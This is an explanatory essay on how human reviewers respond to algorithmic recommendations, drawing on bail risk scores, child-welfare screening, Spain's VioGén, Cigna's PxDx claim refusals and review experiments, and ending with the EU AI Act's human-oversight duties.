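*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) describes how Kentucky judges received risk scores for bail decisions between March 2011 and June 2013. A court officer interviewed each defendant and scored them on a checklist, mostly about criminal history. A total of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. Within 24 hours of the defendant arriving at the jail, the officer phoned a judge and described the defendant and the alleged offence. The officer could also mention the risk level,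 though not the points behind it. The judge then decided in a few minutes. Risk scores were not new to the judges, because Kentucky has scored defendants since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges decisions about bail*.

In June 2011 a state law added a recommendation that judges not set money bail for anyone at low or moderate risk, and it made the risk level a required part of the call. A judge could override the advice by giving the officer a reason, and "flight risk" was enough.

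Legislators decided that this advice would apply to scores below 14, which covered the roughly 90% of defendants at low or moderate risk. Judges had been sparing only 32% of defendants money bail, and to match that, legislators would have had to limit the advice to scores below 4. They had passed the law in response to a growing prison and jail population, and the cutoff they chose reflects that. The recommendation therefore combined a prediction with a policy, and a judge who overrode it might have accepted the prediction but disliked the policy.

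Albright compared low- and moderate-risk cases with high-risk ones, for which the law recommended nothing. The share of defendants spared money bail rose by 15 percentage points, from 31%. Some of this rise may have come from judges who had not previously asked for the risk level. After allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation caused a 30–40% increase for defendants near the high-risk cutoff. Decisions also shifted by about 15 points for people who faced only a misdemeanour charge and had no risk factors. Any judge could see that these defendants were low risk, so the recommendation can have given judges very little new information.

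Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protects judges from blame. In a simplified version of the paper's model, a judge sets money bail when

P(detention) × cost of detention < P(misconduct) × cost of a visible mistake.

If a released defendant commits a crime, the release looks like the judge's mistake and damages the judge's reputation, whereas nobody can tell whether a jailed defendant would have behaved well. When the legislature has recommended release, the judge can share the blame with it, so release is less risky for the judge's reputation and leniency becomes more attractive.

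The data fit this account, but they do not show why the judges acted as they did, and some may have been respecting the legislature's wishes. Neither motive is automation bias, because a judge can consider a case properly and still choose the option that offers political cover.

Even after the 15-point rise from 31%, judges followed the advice in a little under half of cases. The American Constitution Society (2018) reports that the release rate of low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the advice, but the rate rose by only four, from 63% to 67%. This change is smaller than Albright's, probably in part because it counts everyone who got out of jail, including people who would have paid their bail anyway.

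### Uneven overrides

An earlier version of the paper, Albright (2024), also examined race. Before the law, 31% of white defendants and 30% of Black defendants avoided money bail. The recommendation raised that share by 17.5 points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants, and the difference persisted between people with identical scores. Black defendants ended up 9.3 points less likely than white defendants to avoid money bail. If judges had always followed the recommendation, the gap would have been 3.3 points, because Black defendants had higher scores on average.

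Most of this racial difference came from which judges followed the advice, although it looks like selective adherence, with judges following lenient advice more readily for white defendants. Judges who dealt with more Black defendants were less responsive to the recommendation. In more than half of Kentucky's counties, fewer than 5% of defendants are Black, while in a handful more than 30% are. When Albright's analysis allowed for differences in how each judge responded, the racial difference shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. Training individual judges to notice their prejudices might therefore do little to reduce the difference, since the larger problem was that whole courts ignored the advice.

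The race results call for some caution because the data include less than three months from before the law, and the 2025 version of the paper no longer mentions race in its abstract or outline. If the results hold, most of the gap in Kentucky came from human overrides rather than the tool, which is the reverse of the pattern in the hiring experiment. Unequal overriding can widen a gap, as can unequal catch rates.

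Judges outside Kentucky have also responded to risk scores without always following them. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) found that judges sentencing people for felonies gave longer sentences to those with higher scores and shorter ones to those with lower scores. Albright also cites Hausman's study of US immigration detention, where release rates halved after the agency's software stopped recommending release. The predictions changed at the same time, so the change in recommendations may not explain the whole drop.

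### The randomised trial in Dane County

Kentucky's law changed several things at once, and Albright had to separate them statistically. Researchers in Dane County, Wisconsin, avoided this problem by randomly choosing which cases came with a score. Imai and colleagues describe the trial in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). The trial ran for 30 months from 2017 to 2019 and tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a tool that adds up weighted points for nine risk factors. A separate set of rules turns the PSA's scores into a recommendation.

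The judge made the decision at the defendant's first court appearance. The main choice was between a signature bond, which is a promise to return to court, and cash bail. The judge could also order monitoring or drug testing, or tell the defendant to stay away from someone. First appearances are usually short, but a hearing gives a judge more information than a phone call does because both sides can speak. The trial varied whether the judge saw the PSA but not how long the hearing lasted, so it cannot show whether judges defer to the PSA more when they are rushed.

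In the preliminary data, seeing the PSA had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. A later analysis, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), found that it did not significantly improve their accuracy, and that decisions based on the PSA alone would have been worse. So there was little deference to the PSA, and more would not have helped. The first analysis covered a single judge, as *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) points out, so the result may partly reflect that judge's habits.

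### A software fault in Allegheny County

None of these bail studies could measure a catch rate, because nobody knew which recommendations were wrong. An accident in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, came closer to revealing that. When someone calls the county's hotline to report possible child abuse or neglect, a call screener decides whether to send an investigator. Since August 2016, the screener has also seen a score from 1 to 20 from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses public records to predict whether the child will be removed from home or become the subject of another call. If the predicted risk of removal reaches 18, the screen shows a "mandatory" label, and the screener needs a supervisor's approval to decide against an investigation.

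The county later discovered that some of its database queries had wrongly returned zeros, causing the tool to display some wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores the tool should have displayed for 11,802 calls and compared them with what the screeners saw and did.

Screeners took the tool into account. They investigated about 45% of cases both before and after it arrived, but they chose different ones. They investigated 71% of the cases that should have carried the mandatory label, up from 58%. New cases opened after 21% of investigations, up from 18%, which suggests screeners were choosing a little better.

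Screeners did not follow the "mandatory" label automatically. They investigated 66% of all the cases that had the label and 57% of those that had it by mistake, a fairly small difference. Some of the mistakenly labelled cases may still have warranted investigation, so the 57% is not the share of errors that screeners missed. For example, a family whose correct score was 17 counts as wrongly labelled, but the caller may have given good reasons to investigate anyway.

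Screeners did better when the score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated nearly 60% of those whose true score was higher, compared with around 30% of the others. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the rest. The displayed score hardly seemed to matter for families who should have had the mandatory label. Screeners investigated them about as often even when it was more than 12 points too low.

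These were potential omission errors, and screeners avoided many of them. They were worse at spotting scores that were too high. Outside the top range, screeners sent overestimated cases to investigation at about the same rate as correctly scored ones. Such a mistake can put a family through an intrusive investigation that the correct score would not have suggested.

De-Arteaga and colleagues mention a study of Maryland courts, where people had made mistakes in calculating recommended sentences. Judges there tended to discount recommendations that were too harsh, but were more likely to follow ones that were too lenient for violent offences. The two studies differ on which kind of error officials catch more easily. The Maryland errors were human, so a wrong recommendation can influence a judge even if no computer produced it.

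### Why the screeners caught so much

The screeners heard the call and could open the county's records, which still held the correct family history, so they had information that the fault had not affected. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had no such independent source. The screeners had also learned the job before the tool existed, so they knew how to read the raw files. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well. They don't report how much time screeners spent on each call, but they list having time to inspect the records as one likely reason for the result.

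The nature of the fault probably also helped screeners catch it. A query that wrongly returns zero changes the score only for families with something on record, whose files would most alarm a screener who opened them. An error caused by missing records would be harder to catch, because nothing in the file would contradict the score.

Screeners appear to reduce the racial disparities that the tool alone would produce, but this evidence is easy to overstate. Cheng and colleagues studied four years of Allegheny decisions and interviewed screeners for *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022). They calculated that if the tool had decided alone, the investigation rate would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. With screeners deciding, the gap was 9 points. The screeners said they looked at the whole situation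 and adjusted for things the tool could not take into account. The main finding held when the researchers repeated the work with updated county data in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (2022).

The comparison is with a hypothetical county in which software makes every decision, which Allegheny never planned to become, so it does not show that introducing the tool reduced the racial gap. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that the investigation rate fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children, and concluded that the tool had not significantly changed the disparity. The two results are consistent if the screeners' decisions already had a smaller racial gap than the tool's and the screeners mostly kept to their own judgment.

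A narrower gap also doesn't necessarily mean better decisions. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) says Cheng and colleagues found that workers reduced bias by overriding "erroneous decisions", but the evidence on accuracy in Cheng and colleagues' study was more mixed than this summary suggests. Judging whether an override was correct requires knowing what would have happened to the child.

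A tool can also reduce disparities in its users' decisions. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, found that giving workers access to a risk score reduced the racial disparity in investigations of low-risk children. The paper suggests that a low score prompted workers to compare a Black child with other low-risk children instead of relying on a stereotype. Whether human review narrows or widens a disparity seems to depend on whether the tool or the reviewer is more biased, and on whether the reviewer has information the tool lacks.

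### What Spain's 95% can show

Spanish police use a program called VioGén to decide how much protection to give women who report violence by a partner. An officer enters the woman's answers to a series of questions, and the program rates her risk from none to extreme. According to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*, officers occasionally make discreet checks on women with the lowest scores, while women with the highest get an alarm button.

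Officers may overrule the score but accept it about 95% of the time, officials told The New York Times for *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024). Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* gives the same figure and concludes that police are leaving the decision to an algorithm. Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, had offered the government a free internal audit. When nothing came of the offer, it audited the system externally with a charity for survivors of domestic violence (Eticas, 2024). AlgorithmWatch traces the 95% to a 2014 study, so the figures in all three accounts may come from that one study.

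The Times reports that since 2007, current or former partners have killed at least 247 women whom VioGén had assessed. In a judicial review of 98 of these killings, the program had rated 55 of the women at negligible or low risk. These figures don't give VioGén's error rate, because if most women who report violence receive low ratings, many of the deaths will occur among them even when the ratings put women in roughly the right order. About 8% of women rated at negligible risk and 14% of those rated at low risk reported further harm, so the program distinguishes somewhat between those two groups.

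The 95% acceptance rate doesn't show automation bias either, because it doesn't reveal how often officers would have chosen the same level themselves. Suppose they keep 950 of 1,000 scores. The program changed only 30 decisions if they would have chosen the same level for 920 of those women, but 350 if they would have done so for just 600. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* identifies the same problem in the Dane County data. When a judge who has seen the PSA agrees with it, nobody can observe what that judge would have decided alone.

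In Dane County, researchers could compare judges' decisions with recommendations the judges had not seen. In 54.1% of those cases, both favoured a signature bond. The judge could not have been deferring to the recommendation, but an outsider who knew only that the two matched might have counted all of these cases as acceptances.

In Spain, officers may agree with the program's score partly because they enter the answers that produce it. An officer who believes a woman is in danger may record her answers accordingly and then have no reason to change the result. The score would then reflect the officer's own judgment. Some errors are also hard to catch because the officer and the program rely on the same answers. If a frightened woman plays down the violence, her answers will distort both the score and the officer's judgment.

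The effort and risk involved in an override also differ from one system to another, which makes acceptance rates hard to compare.

| Advice | Time to decide | Other information | Share followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky: do not set money bail | A few minutes | A court officer's account of the defendant and the alleged offence | A little under half |
| Allegheny: "mandatory" investigation | Not given with the figure | The call and the county's records | 66% |
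| VioGén: risk level | Not given with the figure | The woman's account and other police evidence | About 95% |

Kentucky's judges decided within minutes and still rejected the advice more than half the time. Evidently, a short deadline does not make officials defer when an override takes two words and is the safer choice for them. Overriding was harder in Allegheny, where a screener who wanted to reject a mandatory label had to persuade a supervisor. A Spanish officer who raises a score commits the police to more protection, while one who leaves it alone can say that the program rated the woman as low risk. If officers think this way, they defer because the score protects them from blame, as Albright suggests judges do, and teaching them about automation bias would not change that incentive.

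A better test would have officers record their own rating before they see the program's, or would follow up known errors as De-Arteaga and colleagues did. Until someone does this, the 95% figure is a good reason to investigate VioGén but not enough to predict the result. The figure also describes an older system. In January 2025 the government announced a major overhaul after questions about the program's effectiveness, according to The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025).

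### Selective adherence

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested for general deference to algorithms in experiments in the Netherlands but found a narrower effect. In the first experiment, participants assessed a teacher after seeing a prediction of the teacher's performance and other evidence that contradicted it. Some read that an algorithm had made the prediction, others that a human expert had. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert.

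The researchers treat this as a failure to find automation bias, which is right if the term means giving more weight to advice from machines than from people. The result is less clear under the definition that Jovchevski and colleagues prefer. Under that definition, someone who neglects contrary evidence because of an algorithm's prediction shows automation bias, even if an expert's prediction would have had the same effect. Participants may have given too much weight to both kinds of advice, and comparing the two cannot rule this out.

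The second experiment again compared advice from an algorithm with advice from a person, and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, a pattern called selective adherence. The source of the advice again made no significant difference. Reviewers who behaved like this would catch a smaller share of a tool's unfavourable mistakes about that minority.

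Alon-Barkat and Busuioc added a third experiment, on Dutch civil servants, before publishing the work in 2023. The civil servants showed neither general deference to the algorithm nor selective adherence. The experiment took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, in which the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud with the help of a discriminatory risk model. The researchers think the scandal made officials more alert to discrimination. This is possible, but they had not tested civil servants before the scandal, so officials may always have differed from the public in this respect.

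In the hiring experiment, by contrast, people who called the advice unimportant mostly resisted advice that was severely biased in line with racial stereotypes. People may be readier to accept a stereotyped prediction about one individual than a shortlist that openly favours one race, because prejudice is easier to see in the shortlist. Judges, police officers and call screeners usually receive advice about one person at a time.

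## What the cases share, and why fast approval hides a tool's bias

Prejudice in a tool's advice is hard to see in a single case, and so is any other fault that shows up only in totals. Patriot crews, targeting officers and hotline screeners all look at one case at a time. At Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, software called PxDx picks out claims to refuse, and doctors sign the refusals in batches. Former employees say the doctors do not open the files.

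| Case | Time per decision | Source of the tool's error | Independent evidence within reach | Do mistakes come to light? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot and the Tornado | About a minute | Very broad criteria for a missile | Very little | Yes, an aircraft was lost |
| Lavender | About 20 seconds by one officer's account, at least three minutes by others' | Loose training labels, phones that had changed hands | Other intelligence, which officers often did not need to consult | Rarely, since the army stopped checking whom it had killed |
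| Minab | Unknown, with over 1,000 targets to review in days | A database entry years out of date | The school's website, newer satellite images | Yes, after more than 150 deaths |
| Cigna's PxDx | 1.2 seconds on average | A fixed list of tests accepted for each illness | The patient's file | Mainly if the patient appeals |
| Hiring experiment | Four minutes for five résumés | A planted preference for one race | The résumés | In real hiring, almost never for rejected applicants |
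| Allegheny hotline | Not reported | Database queries that wrongly returned zeros | The call, the family's records | Mostly if an investigator visits |
| American extra-care program | Not reported | Past spending used as a measure of illness | The patient's medical record | Only when researchers compared groups |

The time allowed varies too much to explain all of these failures. Cigna's doctors faced no emergency, and their employer decided how long they had. Extra time helps only if the reviewer spends it on evidence the tool did not use, such as the Minab school's website.

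The last column is more uniform. Someone had to go back and check for mistakes in every case except those where the mistakes destroyed an aircraft or a school. The table therefore probably gives too much weight to conspicuous failures, because mistakes that leave no trace rarely prompt an inquiry.

### Why one reviewer cannot see the pattern

Suppose again that a tool is wrong in 10% of group A's cases and 4% of group B's. A reviewer finds one wrong recommendation about a member of group A. This error is 2.5 times as likely if the tool's error rate for group A is 10% as it is if the rate is 4%. If the reviewer had thought there was one chance in ten that the rate was 10% rather than 4%, finding the error should raise that to a little over one in five. This is a reason to look further, but most people would treat the error as an ordinary mistake.

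A few dozen cases are not enough either. If the reviewer investigated 20 cases from each group and caught every error, they would still have about a one-in-three chance of finding no more errors in group A than in group B.

A standard formula gives the number of cases needed from each group to detect a difference between two error rates, p₁ and p₂:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

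The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% of tests when the rates are equal. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, which is its chance of detecting a real difference of this size. With rates of 10% and 4%, the formula gives about 280 cases per group, or 560 in all.

These must be verified cases, in which someone has established the right answer independently of the tool. If that takes 15 minutes per case, 560 checks take 140 hours. In that time, one reviewer spending 20 seconds per case approves or rejects 25,200 recommendations. If these are split evenly between the two groups, the tool will have made about 1,260 errors about group A and 504 about group B by the time the checks are finished. None of the quick decisions counts towards the 560, because approving a recommendation does not establish that it was right.

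Smaller differences take much longer to find. To distinguish an error rate of 10% from one of 8%, a study would need about 3,200 verified cases per group and 1,600 hours of checking in total. Fifteen minutes per case is also optimistic for some of this work, since an analyst could hardly establish in that time whether a man in Gaza belonged to an armed group.

An organisation with many reviewers can collect 560 cases in a morning. The obstacles are that someone has to pay for the checking, reviewers who work alone cannot pool what they notice, and the organisation has to know which group each person belongs to.

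### Decisions whose outcomes nobody sees

Verifying cases takes more work than waiting for mistakes to come to light, but many mistakes never do. As in Kentucky, a court may hear about the dangerous people it released but not about the harmless people it jailed.

If developers retrain a court's risk tool on the outcomes of released defendants, they can correct some of its leniency but have little evidence of its harshness. A tool that exaggerated the risk posed by one group would produce few visible failures in that group, and might even look especially safe when used on it.

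Which errors stay hidden depends on the decision. A child-welfare agency learns most about the families it investigates and hears about the others mainly if someone calls again. In Spain, by contrast, the most visible errors are risk ratings that were too low, because a woman whom the police gave little protection may be attacked. A count of known mistakes can therefore make the same tool look too harsh in one setting and too lenient in another.

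### Insurance refusals in 1.2 seconds

In 2023, the investigative news organisation ProPublica and The Capitol Forum examined Cigna's PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") software, using internal documents and interviews with former Cigna employees. Cigna keeps a list of the tests and procedures it accepts for particular illnesses, and the software flags claims that do not match. A company doctor then signs the refusals. One former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 at a time took ten seconds.

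In two months of 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Checking each claim for 15 minutes would have taken 75,000 hours. Cigna also sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had handled. One doctor refused 121,000 claims in the two months, which would take about 40 hours at the average speed.

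Automation bias does not describe this very well. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team developed the system, said that no doctor or nurse reviews PxDx cases, and that requiring them to review each refusal would be an "administrative hassle". The doctors' signatures made the process look like medical review, but if Muney is right, the doctors were not deferring to the software, just as an officer who approves a target under orders is not deferring to Lavender.

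The usual review of a claim by a nurse and then a doctor could cost a few hundred dollars, so paying a small claim was cheaper than refusing it. PxDx made refusals cheap. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list, and estimated that it would refuse more than 17,800 claims a year that it had previously paid. It expected to save $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal. A careful review of each claim could have used up most of that.

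Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx refusal. At that rate, 300,000 refusals would lead to about 15,000 appeals and leave about 285,000 unchallenged. Even an appeal may not reveal a mistake. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, appealed when Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed his vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because he had no previously documented deficiency, although a deficiency is hard to document without a test. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer found that it had been necessary. If van Terheyden had given up after the first appeal, Cigna's records would have shown a refusal confirmed by its own review.

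People who persist like this are probably not typical patients. If one group appeals more often than another, a count of successful appeals will also misstate which group the list treats worse. Cigna's doctors could not easily have compared groups themselves because, according to two of them, the claims did not include the patient's race or gender. No published figure shows how often PxDx refuses valid claims, or whether it does so more often for some groups than for others.

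Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the software automatically approves claims with the correct diagnosis codes. It also said it was "incorrect" that PxDx lets doctors reject claims without examining them, but it declined to explain further and did not answer detailed questions about the numbers. The company has a point about approvals, since ProPublica could not establish how many claims the system pays, so the refusal rate cannot be calculated from the 300,000 refusals. Cigna also pointed out that the reviews happen after treatment and so do not deny anyone care, which limits the harm, but a refusal still leaves the patient with the bill.

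Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), they accuse Cigna of using PxDx to deny thousands of claims "en masse without meaningful medical review". In its answer, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" and that its decisions on the plaintiffs' claims had broken the federal law on employee benefit plans.

In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd allowed part of the case to continue. According to Courthouse News, he found that the plaintiffs had adequately alleged a breach of fiduciary duty, the duty to run a benefit plan in its members' interests, and he let some of them pursue claims under California's unfair-competition law. He dismissed their claims for wrongful denial of benefits, though Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) notes that they could amend these. The ruling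 did not decide whether the allegations were true.

InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that three plaintiffs could not pursue their claims about PxDx after a Cigna medical director stated in an affidavit that the system had not denied their treatment. If the affidavit is right, these patients could not tell from outside which process had refused them. Another plaintiff left the case in August 2026, leaving two, according to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026). Later that month, both sides asked for a new schedule in their *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), under which the plaintiffs' request to represent a wider class of patients would be due on 29 October. The court had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar class action, Snyder, is under way in Connecticut.

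### The extra effort of correcting

A Cigna doctor could sign 50 refusals with a few clicks, but one who doubted a refusal would presumably have had to open the file. In many approval systems, disagreeing takes more work than agreeing. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of this extra work. The researchers asked 2,784 people online to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves, and some were wrong. Half the participants only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while the other half also had to type the right one.

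Each person checked ten tables, and the researchers scored the last seven, of which four came with a wrong figure. People who had to type a replacement made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures. But they also rejected fewer right ones, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%. After statistical adjustment there was no difference in accuracy. (The abstract of *Bias in the Loop* as later published in the Harvard Data Science Review mentions the extra accepted errors but not the accuracy result.)

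So the extra effort pushed people towards the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. This can be worthwhile when the tool is accurate, because needless overrides may do more damage than missed errors. It is less worthwhile for people the tool usually gets wrong. An organisation that tracked only overall accuracy could make overrides harder, see accuracy rise and not notice that more of the tool's errors about a small group were getting through.

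The kind of error mattered much more than the typing. Participants caught 82% of figures with a spelling-type mistake, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of figures copied from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules on which emissions count. Embedded bias tends to resemble these harder errors, because the output looks normal and the fault is in the rule that produced it. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no clear effect. Participants more sceptical of AI caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures.

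These were paid online workers with no stake in the answers. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of automation bias in three studies where experts did tasks like those in their jobs. An experiment on teachers is therefore a useful comparison, although it did not vary how much effort a correction took. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review one piece of student work each. The work already had a mark of 5 out of 10, which the researchers attributed at random to a colleague or an AI. A checklist showed which of the five answers were right, so the fair mark was easy to work out. It was 8 in the version marked too harshly and 2 in the version marked too leniently.

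| Given mark | Average distance from the fair mark, "colleague" | Average distance, "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

A teacher who left the mark at 5 would have been 3 points away, so on average teachers corrected only part of a fairly obvious error. The AI label increased the remaining distance by 0.3 points, or 22%, after statistical adjustment when the original mark was too harsh, but made no significant difference when it was too lenient. Under both labels, though, teachers ended up further from the fair mark when the original was too lenient. The results show that an error's apparent source can affect how fully an expert corrects it, and that this effect can depend on the error's direction.

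The paper's explanation is that teachers saw a strict AI as competent and responsible. This is doubtful because the paper also reports that teachers rated the human grader's ability higher than the AI's, for both harsh and lenient marks. Teachers also gave these ratings after choosing a mark, so the ratings may partly be justifications for that choice. Younger and more technologically confident teachers appeared most affected by the label on a harsh mark, but the differences between groups are uncertain.

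An error of a few tenths of a point on one script would not alarm any teacher. Megalokonomou said in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* that such errors could quickly become serious when multiplied across thousands of classrooms. The researchers could measure the shift only because they knew the fair mark and could average over hundreds of teachers.

### What an approval log leaves out

Most approval systems keep some record, but often only of who approved what and when. The entry is the same whether the reviewer examined the evidence and agreed or clicked without looking.

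A median review time of one second per case is good evidence that nobody is reading the files, but longer times do not show that reviewers are finding the errors. Participants in the emissions experiment spent an average of 54 seconds on tables with a wrong figure and 55 seconds on those with a correct one. They also spent as long on the answers they got wrong as on those they got right. People who spent more time on the whole task caught more errors once the researchers allowed for other differences, but they also rejected more correct figures.

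Even an accurate log of corrections can hide a tool's bias, because it contains only the errors that the reviewer noticed. If the tool errs in 10% of A's cases and 4% of B's, as before, and the reviewer catches 20% of the errors about A and 50% of those about B, the log will contain corrections in 2% of each group's cases. A manager who compared the two figures would conclude that the tool treats the groups alike, although it errs more than twice as often about A and the reviewer misses a larger share of those errors.

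Adding a second reviewer does not necessarily solve this. Beck and colleagues warn that agreement between people who have seen the same AI suggestion may overstate the quality of their answers. If two people each independently catch 31% of the rule-based errors, both will accept the same error 48% of the time, and their agreement would look like confirmation. If they share a misunderstanding of the rule, they will agree on the error even more often.

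Such agreement does further harm if the labels become training data, as past shortlists can. In this example, a company that kept only the labels on which two reviewers agreed would keep nearly half of the rule-based errors and treat them as its most reliable data. Earlier research cited by Beck and colleagues found that people who start from an AI's suggestions make more systematic errors, while people working alone make more random ones. Systematic errors are worse for training because they teach the model a rule, whereas random errors partly cancel out across many examples. Beck and colleagues did not train a model in their own experiment, so it does not show how much of the error would carry over.

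### When software makes bias easier to find

However, there is a good argument that bias is easier to detect in software than in people. A program can score the same 10,000 applications twice overnight, with only the names changed, whereas a recruiter can't judge last year's applicants again with no memory of the first time. People also give reasons that may have nothing to do with what influenced them, as participants in the hiring experiment did when they called advice unimportant even though it had affected their decisions.

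Several of the faults in these cases, including those in the extra-care program and the Allegheny tool, were discovered because software had left records. The average of 1.2 seconds per refusal at Cigna came from the company's own documents. If hundreds of doctors had refused the same claims one by one on paper, a journalist would have struggled to count them.

The argument holds when the records contain something to check the tool against. The extra-care audit worked because health systems had measures of illness as well as spending. Similarly, the Allegheny researchers still had the correct family histories. If the army had kept every score Lavender produced, an auditor could have seen how the scores changed with the threshold or the training data. But they could not have calculated the error rate without independent evidence of who the people were.

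Changing one detail and running the program again can miss bias. A program that never receives a patient's race will pass a test that changes only the race, but it can still underestimate how ill Black patients are if it measures illness by spending on care. An audit of the software also gives only the tool's error rate. To find out how many people the errors affect, the auditor also needs good records of what reviewers did with the wrong outputs.

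Access to records is often the larger difficulty. Aylin Caliskan, senior author of the hiring study, told the University of Washington that real hiring data are "almost impossible" to get because of sensitivity and privacy concerns. In the California case, *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* shows that Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents by August 2026, three years after the patients sued. Records make an audit possible, but the organisation that holds them may have little reason to start one.

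Speed is less of a problem for auditors than for reviewers, because auditors can examine a sample of fast decisions slowly afterwards. How much that helps depends on whether anyone can undo the decisions. If an audit found valid claims among those refused through PxDx, Cigna could still pay them. An audit of Lavender after the strikes could improve the choice of later targets, but it couldn't help the people the army had already killed by mistake.

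## Legal duties and tested countermeasures

An organisation with little reason to audit its own tool may still have a legal duty to supervise it. The European Union's AI Act sets out such a duty in more specific terms than the laws of Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda or South Africa, according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025). Article 14 of the Act names automation bias, the only cognitive bias the Act mentions. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), Laux and Ruschemeier say they know of no earlier EU law that names a cognitive bias.

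### What the Act requires

Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, which include software for hiring, education and policing, and AI safety components in products such as medical devices. The company that develops the system, called the provider, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Under the July 2026 text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output.

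The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out separate duties for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. That minimum may be too short to preserve evidence of some mistakes. For example, Nick van Terheyden's successful appeal against Cigna ended seven months after his blood test.

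The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But this rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law, and police and border forces are likely to be among the main users of such systems.

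### What it leaves open

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 14's clause on automation bias is more than a duty to print a notice, because the article requires oversight to be effective and an untested notice may have no effect. A provider could still read the clause the narrower way, because the article contains no minimum review time, catch rate or other measure of whether oversight works.

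The provider bears this duty but controls only some of the causes of automation bias. It can improve the interface and the instructions, but the deployer decides how many cases each reviewer gets and how long they have. Laux and Ruschemeier think it plausible that deployers share the duty, since Article 26 requires them to train and support their reviewers. If they are right, an employer who allowed 20 seconds for a check that takes five minutes might be breaking the law, but no court can settle this until the duties apply.

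Proving a breach would be hard. A single wrong approval seldom shows automation bias, because the reviewer may have had other reasons for it, and recreating the review process as an experiment would usually cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine what reviewers had been told and the time stamps on their decisions. Time stamps can show that a review was impossibly short but, as in the emissions experiment, may not distinguish good reviews from bad ones.

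The right answer may also be disputed. Suppose a provider promises that its hiring tool will select women at no less than 80% of the rate for men. If an employer invites three of ten women and four of ten men, the ratio is 75%, and the reviewer must decide whether a difference of one person is unfair. The provider's threshold would not settle the question, because EU discrimination law has relied more on context than on statistics.

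These duties may not apply to some tools. A provider can decide for itself that a system in a listed field is not high-risk, for instance because the system is not meant to replace or influence an earlier human assessment without proper human review. But a tool that only comments on a decision can still change it if the reviewer defers to the tool.

### When the duties begin

The duties for stand-alone systems such as hiring software were due to apply from 2 August 2026. A few days before then, a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus delayed them, mainly because the technical standards companies would use to show compliance were not ready. The duties will now apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Cooley. Spain's AI agency, AESIA, has published a guideline on Article 14.

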